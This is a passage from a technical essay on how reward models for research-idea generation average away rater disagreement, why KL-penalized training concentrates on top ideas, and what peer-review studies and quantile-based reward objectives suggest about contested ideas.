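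In the five-idea example, the average win rates are 0.825 for A, 0.575 for B, 0.5 for C, 0.5 for D and 0.1 for E. C and D tie, although C's supporters gave it 10 and D's gave it only 9. A comparison records which idea a rater prefers but not how strongly, so C's win rate would stay at 0.5 even if its supporters could give it 100, which would raise its mean to 32.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues express this by rewriting the Borda count. The Borda count in effect replaces each score with its percentile among that rater's scores, then averages the percentiles. If a rater's scores roughly follow a bell curve, a given difference in score changes the percentile most near the middle of the range, so very high and very low scores count for less than they would in a mean.

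Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this. If C's supporters scored it 15 instead of 10, every rater would still prefer the same idea in every pair, but C would have the highest mean instead of A. A method that uses only the comparisons can't distinguish these cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general comparisons can't recover the ranking by mean. The ranking from comparisons does match the ranking by mean if the scores for every idea scatter around its mean in the same way. But scores for a contested idea scatter more widely than scores for a consensus idea, so the match isn't guaranteed when ranking one against the other, which is the case that matters most here.

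A judge that names only a winner, as the Scientific Judge does, discards even more of the disagreement. If it learned from expert comparisons instead of citations and always picked the majority's choice, A would beat C every time, and the three raters who prefer C would not affect the outcome. The win rates would become 1 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.375 for C and D, and 0 for E.

People have proposed Borda scoring for grant proposals too. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned a pilot in which applicants would review each other's work. Each would rank seven proposals, and a proposal would earn 0 to 6 points from each ranking. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the plan before it began. They gave every proposal a true merit equal to its rank, with higher numbers for better proposals, and let reviewers estimate it with a typical error of 2.5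 places. For one controversial proposal, they also shifted each reviewer's estimate up or down by 5 places with equal probability, which split the reviewers without changing their average opinion.

Controversy reduced the chance of funding for a strong proposal with a merit of 23, but increased it for a weaker one with a merit of 17, which wouldn't normally have won funding. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, the strong proposal loses out because it already ranks near the top of most piles, where an enthusiastic reviewer can add few points but a hostile one can take away many.

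Luck probably explains part of the weaker proposal's gain, since a group of seven reviewers will sometimes contain mostly supporters. A reward model that averages over a large population of raters would remove that luck but would still penalize the strong proposal, because its supporters could raise its score only slightly. The simulated reviewers also ranked proposals honestly. The actual plan offered bonus points to reviewers whose rankings matched the group's, which would give them a reason to hide unusual enthusiasm. The simulation tests only the scoring rule, not how NSF reviewers behaved in the pilot.

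### How far training concentrates on the top

An idea with a slightly lower mean might still appear often, and the KL penalty determines how often. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mu(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the penalized objective turns it into

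$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

If the reference model proposes the five ideas equally often, the best policy proposes them in these proportions:

| Idea | Mean score | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
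| A | 7.0 | 47% | 87% |
| B | 6.5 | 28% | 12% |
| C | 5.8 | 14% | 0.7% |
| D | 5.5 | 10% | 0.2% |
| E | 1.9 | 0.3% | almost 0 |

An idea that all ten raters scored 5.8 would get the same share as C. A one-point lead multiplies an idea's odds by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 55 when $\beta$ is 0.25. At $\beta = 0.25$, about 99% of the proposals are A or its close variant B.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every option that has some under the reference model. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy settles on a few high-reward outputs and neglects others that are just as good. In practice the guarantee may not help much, since at $\beta = 0.25$ the policy would propose E about once in 830 million attempts.

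GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this loss of variety comes from the objective, so a better training algorithm would only reach the narrow optimum more reliably. At that optimum, the ratio of two ideas' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. They write that with $\beta$ at 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single solution. Tong and colleagues used the same value to train the Scientific Thinker. If the rewards were fixed, a lead of 0.01 in win rate would multiply an idea's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. This is only a rough guide, because the Thinker's rewards depend on rival ideas generated by the same policy, which changes during training, and training runs normally stop well before the optimum.

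The best policy also depends on the reference model. When two ideas have the same mean score, the policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model proposes one idea a hundred times as often as another, the rarer idea's mean must be 4.6 points higher for the policy to propose both equally often when $\beta$ is 1, and 1.15 points higher when $\beta$ is 0.25. A weaker penalty therefore helps the rarer idea only if its mean is already higher. Contested ideas may well start out rare, since a language model was presumably trained on more text about popular ones.

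Rewards fitted to comparisons lead to similar concentration. For two options, Slocum and colleagues show that combining the Bradley–Terry model with a KL penalty gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to the alternative. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, a preference of 80% against 20% turns into a policy that picks the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. In a straight choice between A and C, where three raters in ten prefer C, the policy would propose C about once for every 4,800 times it proposed A.

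Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the concentration because one coefficient controls both how varied the policy is and how close it stays to the reference model. This is compatible with the finding that weakening the penalty makes the concentration worse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Slocum and colleagues propose a separate coefficient for variety. At one setting, the policy picks each of two options in proportion to the raters' preferences, apart from the reference model's influence.

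That would make C competitive with A again. But when the reward is a mean score, a general push for variety helps every idea with a lower mean, including one that all ten raters consider mediocre. It makes the policy less concentrated but adds no information about which ideas have strong supporters.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how a policy becomes concentrated during training. In a simplified model without a penalty, they show that the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

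$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average. Because $p_i$ multiplies it, a common above-average outcome gains faster than an equally good but less common one. When the five ideas are proposed equally often, the average reward is 5.34, so a proposal of C initially receives a positive update. As A and B become more common, the average rises above 5.8, and each proposal of C then receives a negative update.

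Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when a policy maximizes expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. The penalized optimum above can keep several outcomes, so this conclusion is too strong if it means that the policy must end up with one. The feedback does appear in their experiments. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Their alternative, which divides each reward by how often the outcome occurs, covered all four regions. Its advantage was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid.

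### How much variety language models lose

Language models produce less varied text after further training, but reinforcement learning is only one of several causes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. It measures how much features such as the setting vary among each model's stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned models' stories varied substantially less, and larger models generally lost more variety. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of maximizing a reward.

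Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could measure how each training stage affected diversity because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released a copy after each one. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the line of models trained to reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning then restored 4 percentage points. In the line trained to answer directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38 points and reinforcement learning another 5.

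When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, 93% of its diversity survived, which seems to weaken the claim that reinforcement learning causes the narrowing. But the reinforcement learning stage in the two main lines used rewards that a program could check, with no KL penalty. Such rewards usually give all correct answers the same score, whereas a research-taste reward can score almost every idea differently. Even with checkable rewards, reinforcement learning sometimes removed much more diversity. On a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the direct-answering line, apparently by favouring the most common correct method.

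The stage between those two, direct preference optimization (DPO), may be a better comparison. DPO trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and Slocum and colleagues show that it has the same penalized optimum as the usual method. It removed 23 points of diversity in the direct-answering line but only 4 in the reasoning line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier imitation training, which had already left the reasoning models with little variety to lose. The 23-point drop is therefore consistent with the theory, but it isn't a general estimate of how much variety preference training removes.

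Of the tasks tested, creative writing is the most like proposing research, because many different answers can be good. The base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 effectively distinct ones. Full training reduced that number to about 2.6 in both lines but raised average quality, with a language-model judge preferring their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it, presumably because their reward did not involve stories.

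Karouzos and colleagues also found that word choice in the reasoning models' stories became more varied even as the meanings converged. A developer who checked research proposals for repeated phrases could miss the same kind of narrowing. It would be more useful to group proposals generated before and after training with a taste reward by their underlying idea, then check whether the ideas that disappeared had a few strong supporters or whether nobody had rated them highly.

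## Whether contested ideas are undervalued: evidence from peer review

Ignoring disagreement is a mistake only if disagreement carries useful information. Among ideas with the same mean score, those that split the raters would have to turn out better, in some way that matters, than those everyone found decent. We can't determine this mathematically, but we might from peer review, because funding agencies have long ranked proposals by average score.

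In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) describe how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, chooses which applications to fund. A panel of about twenty reviewers scores each application from 1 (best) to 9. The NIH averages the scores and funds applications in order, starting with the best, until the money runs out. It departs from this order about 5% of the time.

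It is hard to check whether this ranking is a good one. Funders only see the outcomes of projects they fund, and they probably rejected proposals with one enthusiast and several sceptics. The NIH also destroys individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*). Most of the evidence is therefore indirect.

### How scientists would use the spread

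Carson and colleagues made up scores to replace the missing ones. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and asked each to play the official who decides what to fund. Participants ranked four projects in each of four rounds. Each project had the title and abstract of a real grant, plus 30 scores from an imaginary panel, shown with their average and spread. The experimental design set the scores independently of the grant's quality, so Carson and colleagues could separate participants' preference for a wide spread from their preference for the project itself.

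They then estimated how much weight participants gave to the mean and to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Someone following the NIH's rule would give the variance no weight. The participants gave it a little, and would accept a mean 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. That is roughly the same as ranking projects by

$$\text{mean} + 0.1 \times \text{variance}$$

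In the five-idea example, C has a variance of 7.56, so the correction would raise its score from 5.8 to about 6.6. That puts C just ahead of B, which has zero variance and stays at 6.5, but still behind A at 7.0. E would rise from 1.9 to 2.6 and stay last. These figures are rough because the rating scales differ slightly, but they give a sense of how small the correction is.

The preference was stronger among people who knew the topic. Carson and colleagues measured closeness to the topic by the overlap between a project's subject terms and those of the participant's own grants. At average closeness, variance counted about 10% as much as the mean. It counted 16% as much at one standard deviation closer, and almost nothing at one standard deviation further away. Closeness had this effect among participants who said they always opened the abstracts, but not among those who rarely or never did.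 Plausibly, insiders can guess what the reviewers disagreed about and judge whether the disagreement is a good sign.

Once the model included variance, participants showed no extra preference for scores that fell into two camps. Such splits were rare in the experiment, so the estimate is imprecise. Replacing a middling score with the best one also helped a project about as much as replacing it with the worst one hurt it. The study therefore gives little support to favouring proposals with one passionate backer.

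In a separate experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned they could afford only three. The project they dropped tended to have a higher variance than the ones they kept, so they became less tolerant of disagreement when money was tight, which is when a ranking matters most. When they could afford a fifth project, they didn't pick a high-variance one.

Carson and colleagues estimate that using the scientists' preferences would change about 5% of funded projects, or 10% if the preferences came from those closest to the topic. But the study measures only what scientists prefer, not how the preferred projects would have turned out. Only about 9% of the people contacted completed either experiment, and the money was hypothetical. Hutchins (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Choose Your Moments"*, calls it "an interesting study on review decision-making", which describes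 its scope well.

### Whether reviewers are too hard on risk

Reviewers could undervalue contested ideas if they disagree mainly about risk and penalize risk too heavily. There is some evidence for both conditions.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer Review*, varied the risks and weaknesses described in mock reviews and asked experienced reviewers to score the proposals. The risks predicted scores more strongly than the strengths, and were a source of variation between reviewers. Gallo and Schmaling suggest intervening to make reviews more reliable, so they treat at least part of this disagreement as a problem to fix. They also warn that the emphasis on risk may keep risky but high-impact science from getting support.

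Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for a penalty on risky research in the NIH's renewal decisions. Their data cover 103,164 funding cycles of the agency's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015, of which 45.2% led to a renewal. They measured each cycle's risk in four ways from the papers it produced, then compared the riskiest tenth of cycles with the safest tenth, controlling for features of the investigator, grant and institution.

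| What counted as risky | Gap in renewal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A mix of big hits and failures | 9.5 lower |
| Work that displaced earlier research | 11.1 lower |
| A turn away from the investigator's past work | 6.9 lower |
| Distance from what others in the field studied | 4.0 lower |

Novelty, unlike risk, was associated with higher renewal rates. A grant counted as more novel when more of the topic pairings in its papers were recent, meaning that the two topics had first appeared together in the medical literature within the previous three years. So reviewers can like new combinations of ideas and still dislike risky projects.

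A penalty for risk could be sensible, since many risky projects fail, but Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty is probably too large. Part of their evidence is that patents cited the papers from riskier renewed grants more often. If reviewers demand more of risky grants, the ones that get through should do better. But the pattern reversed for the mix of hits and failures after they controlled for the earlier cycle's productivity. The comparison also averages over all renewed grants, including many that were never close to the cutoff, so riskier grants could have a higher average even if reviewers held every grant to the same standard. Since individual scores don't exist, the study can't show whether the penalized grants were the ones their panels disagreed about.

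Evidence from the US Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) comes closer to testing disagreement itself. Its program directors read the reviews but make their own choices. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites Goldstein and Kearney's finding that the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed more, and those they called creative. The resulting projects showed no significant loss in short-term performance.

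That is encouraging for contested ideas, but it doesn't show that disagreement predicts success. The directors chose particular disputed proposals for their own reasons, and a formula that funded the proposals with the widest spread of scores might have picked quite different ones. Short-term performance is also a poor way to judge a risky project. The finding does suggest that a knowledgeable person can back contested proposals without getting obviously worse results.

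Conference committees use discretion too. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 23,444 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Among papers with average scores in the borderline range or above, those with more reviewer disagreement were less likely to be accepted. Among papers averaging below 5, accepted papers had more widely spread scores than rejected ones, so a few high ratings sometimes got a paper accepted despite its low average. These findings don't show whether the committees were right to treat disagreement this way.

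### Review scores and later disruption

If average scores reward consensus, they might be poor at finding work that changes a field's direction. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared ICLR review scores with a measure of disruption calculated from citations between ICLR papers. The measure gives each paper two vectors, which represent its place relative to earlier and later work. The disruption score is one minus their cosine similarity. It is near zero when later work continues in the direction the paper came from, because the vectors then point the same way, and high when later work took a different direction.

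The mean review score had a rank correlation of −0.003 with disruption, and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average disruption, 0.760 and 0.762. So an average score seems to be no help in finding disruptive papers. The variance of the scores did no better, with a correlation of −0.005, so these data give no evidence that reviewers' disagreement is a sign of disruptive work.

Huang also reports a group of papers whose disruption ranked far above their review scores, but this is mostly because the group was defined as papers with high disruption and low or divided scores. The comparison between topics is more interesting. Text-to-video generation and vision transformers ranked well above their disruption in review scores, while quantum machine learning showed the reverse. Huang concludes that reviewers overrate fashionable areas and underrate niche ones. This fits the worry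 about consensus, but when two rankings are unrelated, any topic that reviewers like will tend to look overrated.

The disruption measure also has problems. In a small test of 50 papers, it was good at identifying the most-cited papers but no better than chance at matching a language model's labels of which papers were disruptive. It ranked an influential paper on score-based diffusion models at only the 26th percentile, because later work stayed close to what that paper had built on. The correlations with review scores are labelled as covering only the 8,586 accepted papers, which would exclude the contested work that committees rejected. And 71.2% of rejected submissions never reappeared in any index that Huang searched. The study is therefore weak evidence for either side, though it gives no reason to treat disagreement as a marker of disruption.

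### What reviewers disagree about

Wang cites a study of 49 journals by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which reviewers' disagreement was statistically similar at every level of novelty, contrary to the common assumption that they disagree most about novel work. Designing a reward to protect contested ideas might therefore be the wrong way to get novel ones.

Presentation can also divide reviewers. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared the language of 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with their published reviews. Promotional wording in the introduction was correlated with disagreement about novelty for moderately novel papers, but the relationship was negligible for very novel or barely novel ones. All the papers had been accepted, so the pattern could differ among rejected papers. Still, some of the spread in scores may depend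 on how an author pitched the idea, which a language model can vary without changing the idea itself.

Earlier attempts to link disagreement with citations gave mixed results. Barnett and colleagues, whose work Wang summarizes, found no relationship among 227 funded applications, whether they measured disagreement by the standard deviation or the range of the scores. But those 227 came from 2,063 applications, and most proposals with one strong supporter had presumably been rejected, so their citations could not be counted. Xie and colleagues used ICLR submissions, which include rejected papers, and found that papers with less consistent scores received more citations.

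### The golden-ticket study

Wang tests the case for contested work more directly. A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version of it since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Proposals that could qualify for one are fairly common. In one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals received at least one vote above the funding line.

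The argument for the ticket is that the lone supporter has seen something that the average hides. The argument against it is that the supporter may simply have made a mistake. Suppose every score $s_i$ equals the proposal's true quality $q$ plus an independent error that follows the same bell curve for all $n$ reviewers. How well a given $q$ fits the scores then depends on the sum of squared errors, which splits into two parts:

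$$\sum_i (s_i - q)^2 = \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 + n(\bar{s} - q)^2$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the panel's mean score. The spread of the scores around their mean doesn't depend on $q$, so only the last term helps in estimating quality. Under these assumptions, the mean contains all the information in the scores about the proposal's quality, and a lone high score adds nothing beyond its effect on the mean. The golden ticket makes sense only if the assumptions fail, for example because the supporter knows the area better than the other reviewers.

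Wang tested this on 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 because its rating scale differed. Each paper had a score from each of its reviewers, and many of the papers later appeared elsewhere and gathered citations. Wang asked which rejected papers different rules would have chosen if the conference had had some extra places each year.

Three made-up panels with the same mean show how the rules differ:

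| Scores | Mean | Highest score | Variance | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 3, 3 | 4.25 | 8 | 4.69 | 5 |
| 6, 6, 4, 1 | 4.25 | 6 | 4.19 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.25 | 5 | 0.19 | 1 |

The three panels rank the same by mean score, and the panel with one enthusiast ranks close to the panel with one harsh critic by variance. The gap between the top two scores distinguishes the panel with the enthusiast. Wang standardized all scores within each year, then used this gap to measure lone support after removing its linear relationship with the panel's mean and the number of reviewers.

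The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, counting citations over two years. The gain from a rule $r$ with a budget $B$ is the average percentile of the papers it selects, minus the average expected from a lottery over the same rejected papers:

$$\Delta_r(B) = \bar{y}(S_r(B)) - \mu_L(B)$$

The budget is a share of the number of papers accepted that year. At 10%, each rule selected 686 papers in total.

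| Rule | Gain at 1% budget | Gain at 5% budget | Gain at 10% budget | 95% interval at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 10.69 | 6.99 | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | 9.23 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Variance | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone support | 3.77 | −2.51 | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

At a 10% budget, papers selected by mean score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those with the strongest lone support. The gap was larger in the other periods and citation windows that Wang examined, reaching 12.15 points. Selecting by lone support did about as well as drawing lots. Wang counts these two methods as equivalent at this budget because the 90% interval for their difference fell within 5 points of zero. However, Wang chose that margin after seeing preliminary results, and the equivalence test fails with a 3-point margin or a 5% budget.

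The highest score, given by the most enthusiastic reviewer, did well mainly because it was a rough guide to what the whole panel thought. A paper with a high top score usually has a high mean too. Once Wang removed the linear effect of the mean and the number of reviewers, the highest score's gain fell from 5.61 to −1.29, with an interval that included zero.

Wang also ran a test that did not use rankings. He took rejected papers with at least one score above that year's estimated acceptance threshold and paired each with a paper that had none, matching them on year, number of reviewers and mean score. Among the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the papers with a score above the threshold ranked 0.17 points higher, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. At the same mean score, having a reviewer who would have accepted the paper therefore made no detectable difference.

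The variance results are less clear. Variance beat lone support by 3.02 points at the 10% budget, and it also beat the lottery when Wang used a three-year citation window or left out the 2024 papers. This is consistent with the positive relationship Xie and colleagues found. However, Wang removed the mean's influence from the measure of lone support but not from the variance, so some of the variance's lead could come from the mean. The variance also did 4.72 points worse than the mean itself.

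### How much the result can carry

The same adjustment affects how to read the 7.75-point gap, because it deliberately removes any linear relationship between the measure of lone support and the mean, the strongest predictor available. The measure fairly tests whether lone support adds information, but it doesn't simulate how people would use golden tickets. A real reviewer with one ticket would presumably use it on the best proposal that was about to fail, and would consider things that never appeared in a score. Wang acknowledges that the study leaves this possibility open.

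ICLR's small panels also make it hard to tell how much support a contested idea has among experts. Suppose four randomly drawn reviewers score an idea that three in ten experts love, like C. The chance that exactly one of them is a supporter is 41%. For an idea that only one in ten supports, like E, it is 29%. A single supporter is therefore weak evidence that an idea has a substantial following rather than almost none. And when two of C's supporters are on the same panel, the gap between the top two scores is zero, so the paper fails the lone-support rule. A reward model fitted to many raters could, in principle, detect a steady minority of 30%. We can't tell from Wang's data whether such minorities tend to be right.

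The rejected papers also exclude the contested papers that committees accepted. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR sometimes accepts papers with low averages and a few high ratings, so the most convincing lone supporters may have already persuaded the committees. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the rejected papers contain the weaker cases, and lone support looks less informative among them than it is across all submissions.

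A more basic difficulty is that citations also reflect the research community's opinion, only later. A panel's average opinion may predict citations partly because it resembles the average opinion of the people who will do the citing. If the community undervalues certain ideas and continues to do so, those ideas will look like failures in this study. The two-year window makes this worse for work that takes time to catch on.

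An average percentile also can't detect rare breakthroughs, because percentiles put a paper with thousands of citations barely above one with a few hundred. If a rule selects 100 papers, and two transform their field and land at the 100th percentile while the other 98 average the 49th, the overall average is 50.02. A lottery whose picks average the 50th percentile would score almost the same, although most people would much rather have the rule's papers. As Wang writes, "A null on the mean is not a null on the tail." Golden tickets are meant to find those rare successes, so this is the biggest gap in the case against them.

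Wang found no usable citation record for 30.2% of the rejected papers. Under three different assumptions about the missing outcomes, lone support did slightly worse than the lottery, by 0.69 to 1.52 points. Without any assumption, its gain over the lottery could be anywhere from −31 to 30 points. The missing papers could hide a real advantage, but for the rule to gain 5 points over the lottery, those with lone support would need to rank 18 points above the average rejected paper, assuming the other missing papers matched that average.

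It is also unclear how well this carries over from papers to proposals. ICLR reviewers see a paper's results, whereas proposal reviewers have to guess whether the idea will work, so the mean score may be a weaker guide for proposals. Wang cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in which reviewers' scores barely distinguished the grants that led to a highly cited paper from those that didn't (0.52 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5). But this study, too, could include only funded grants, and leaving out low-scoring proposals makes scores look less predictive.

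### What each side may conclude

Supporters of contested ideas can reasonably argue that disagreement deserves a closer look. Their best evidence involves people who read the proposals. Program directors at ARPA-E chose among disputed projects, and the scientists who gave the most weight to variance were those who knew the topic and had opened the abstract. This evidence doesn't support an automatic bonus for proposals with widely spread scores, because a formula that uses only scores can't distinguish a promising dispute from a careless review.

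Critics can say that a lone high score on a panel of three to five has shown no value for predicting average citations beyond its contribution to the mean score. Someone who wants to fund a few additional reliable papers should continue down the existing list. But critics can't conclude that the mean identifies breakthroughs, or that a minority view is worthless when it persists across many experts.

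Funders could narrow the disagreement with records they already have. Wang suggests starting with Villum Fonden, which can identify the proposals that won funding through a single reviewer's vote and follow the applicants it turned down. A fair test would compare those proposals with the ones other rules would have chosen for the same money. To address the main argument for golden tickets, it would also need to run long enough and cover enough grants to count rare successes.

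## Quantile and upper-tail objectives

A developer who wants to back minorities that persist across many experts has to reward ideas by something other than the mean. The usual alternatives give extra weight to the high end of an idea's scores, by using a high quantile, the average of the top few scores, or the mean plus a bonus for spread. The proof that the spread drops out doesn't apply to these rewards, because two ideas with the same mean can now earn different amounts. But they help different minorities, and a policy can exploit some of these rewards more easily than others.

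### Scoring the five ideas again

The $\tau$-quantile of an idea $y$ is the lowest score that at least a share $\tau$ of raters stay at or below:

$$Q_\tau(y) = \min\{\, s : P(u(y,z) \le s) \ge \tau \,\}$$

The probability is over raters $z$. The top-score mean is the average of an idea's $k$ highest scores. The spread bonus gives each idea the value $\mu(y) + \lambda\,\sigma(y)$, where $\sigma(y)$ is the standard deviation of its scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus.

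| Idea | Mean | 0.7 quantile | 0.8 quantile | 0.95 quantile | Mean of top three | Mean + 0.5σ | Mean + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 5.8 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| D | 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| E | 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

The 0.8 quantile and the top-three mean both put C and D above the consensus ideas and leave E last. The other two quantile levels give quite different rankings, and it's easy to see why. Suppose a share $q$ of raters gives an idea a high score $h$ and everyone else gives it $l$. A share $1-q$ then sits at $l$, so the quantile equals $l$ if $1-q \ge \tau$ and $h$ otherwise. The supporters' score counts only when

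$$q > 1 - \tau$$

A 0.8 quantile reflects a minority's high scores only if the minority makes up more than 20% of the raters. A 0.95 quantile lowers that threshold to 5%, which is low enough to count E's lone supporter. At 0.7 the threshold is 30%, and C's supporters don't count because they make up exactly 30% of the raters. The right level depends on how often minorities of each size turn out to be right, which we can't learn from small conference panels.

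A quantile objective can also change abruptly. If a reward model raised its estimate of C's support from 30% to 31%, C's mean would rise by 0.06 points, but its 0.7 quantile would jump from 4 to 10. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) addresses a similar instability by averaging the quantiles just below the target level. If a developer averaged the rater quantiles from 0.6 to 0.7 in this way, the same change in estimated support would raise C's score only from 4 to 4.6.

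The top-score mean has no such jump. If it averages the top share $t$ of raters and the supporters fill only part of that group, the idea scores $l + (q/t)(h-l)$. It beats a consensus idea with mean $m$ when

$$\frac{q}{t} > \frac{m-l}{h-l}$$

The condition is the same as for the ordinary mean, except that supporters must make up a large enough share of the top group instead of all raters. C's supporters must make up more than half of that group, so C beats A when the average covers the top five raters or fewer and ties with A at six. E beats A only when the average covers just the highest score.

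With a spread bonus, C passes A once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.44, and E passes A at about 1.9. The scientists whom Carson and colleagues studied would not have ranked C above A, because their preference for variance was worth about 0.8 points to C, and C needs 1.2 to pass A.

The bonus has a worse defect, which is that an idea can gain from harsher critics. If one of A's ten raters changed a 7 to a 0, A's mean would fall to 6.3 and its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 2.1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ its reward would go up, from 7 to 7.35. In general, if a share $q$ of raters turns against a unanimously rated idea, the reward rises whenever

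$$\lambda > \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

For one rater in ten, the threshold is one third. Any bonus large enough to lift C above A would therefore also reward the policy for alienating a tenth of the raters. A quantile or a top-score mean can't rise when a rater lowers a score.

### Learning a quantile from ratings

A reward model can learn a quantile directly from scores. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, does this with a lopsided loss. If the model predicts $\hat s$ and a rater gives $s$, the loss is

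$$\tau\,(s - \hat s) \;\text{ if } s \ge \hat s, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(\hat s - s) \;\text{ if } s < \hat s$$

At $\tau = 0.8$, predicting a point too low adds four times as much loss as predicting a point too high. For idea C, the total loss over the ten raters is 14.4 for a prediction of 4, 12.6 for the mean of 5.8, and 8.4 for a prediction of 10, so the model learns to predict 10. At $\tau = 0.7$, every prediction from 4 to 10 has the same loss of 12.6, so a fitted model could predict any value in that range.

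Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles for each of 19 rated attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then takes a weighted average of the attributes at each quantile level. For research ideas, this could indicate strong overall support that no rater expressed. Suppose three raters in ten give an idea 10 for novelty, a different three give it 10 for feasibility, and all the other scores are 4. Both 0.8 quantiles are 10, so their average is 10. But no rater gave the idea 10 for both, and averaging each rater's two scores first gives a 0.8 quantile of 7. A developer who wants to preserve the views of real minorities of supporters should combine each rater's attribute scores before taking the quantile.

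Replacing the mean with a quantile or upper-tail objective changes which idea wins, but training still concentrates on the winner. With the 0.8 quantile as the reward and equal starting frequencies, the best policy at $\beta = 0.25$ would propose C 98% of the time and D most of the remaining time. If scores are capped at 10, many ideas may tie with a quantile of 10, and the policy would then favour the tied ideas that were already common.

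### Quantiles across raters and across runs

Despite its similar name, quantile reinforcement learning usually takes the quantile over something else. In *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the goal is to maximize a chosen quantile of the total reward a policy collects in one run. Each action in a given state has a fixed reward, but chance affects which state comes next, so the total varies from run to run. Raising the quantile level shifts the policy from cautious to aggressive.

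Applied to research ideas, the two objectives would be

$$\text{across raters: } \sum_y \pi(y)\, Q_\tau(y) \qquad \text{across runs: } \min\{\, r : P_{y \sim \pi}(\mu(y) \le r) \ge \tau \,\}$$

The quantile across runs still uses each idea's mean score. At $\tau = 0.8$, its maximum is A's mean of 7, which a policy reaches by proposing A more than 20% of the time. The quality of the other proposals doesn't affect the result, so the objective doesn't require proposing A every time, but it doesn't reward proposing C either. Only the quantile across raters responds to disagreement about an idea. The distinction is less clear if one randomly chosen rater scores each run, because the rewards then vary with both the idea and the rater.

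*OrderGrad* applies the same approach to language models. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OrderGrad*, sort the rewards of $k$ sampled answers and give each rank its own weight:

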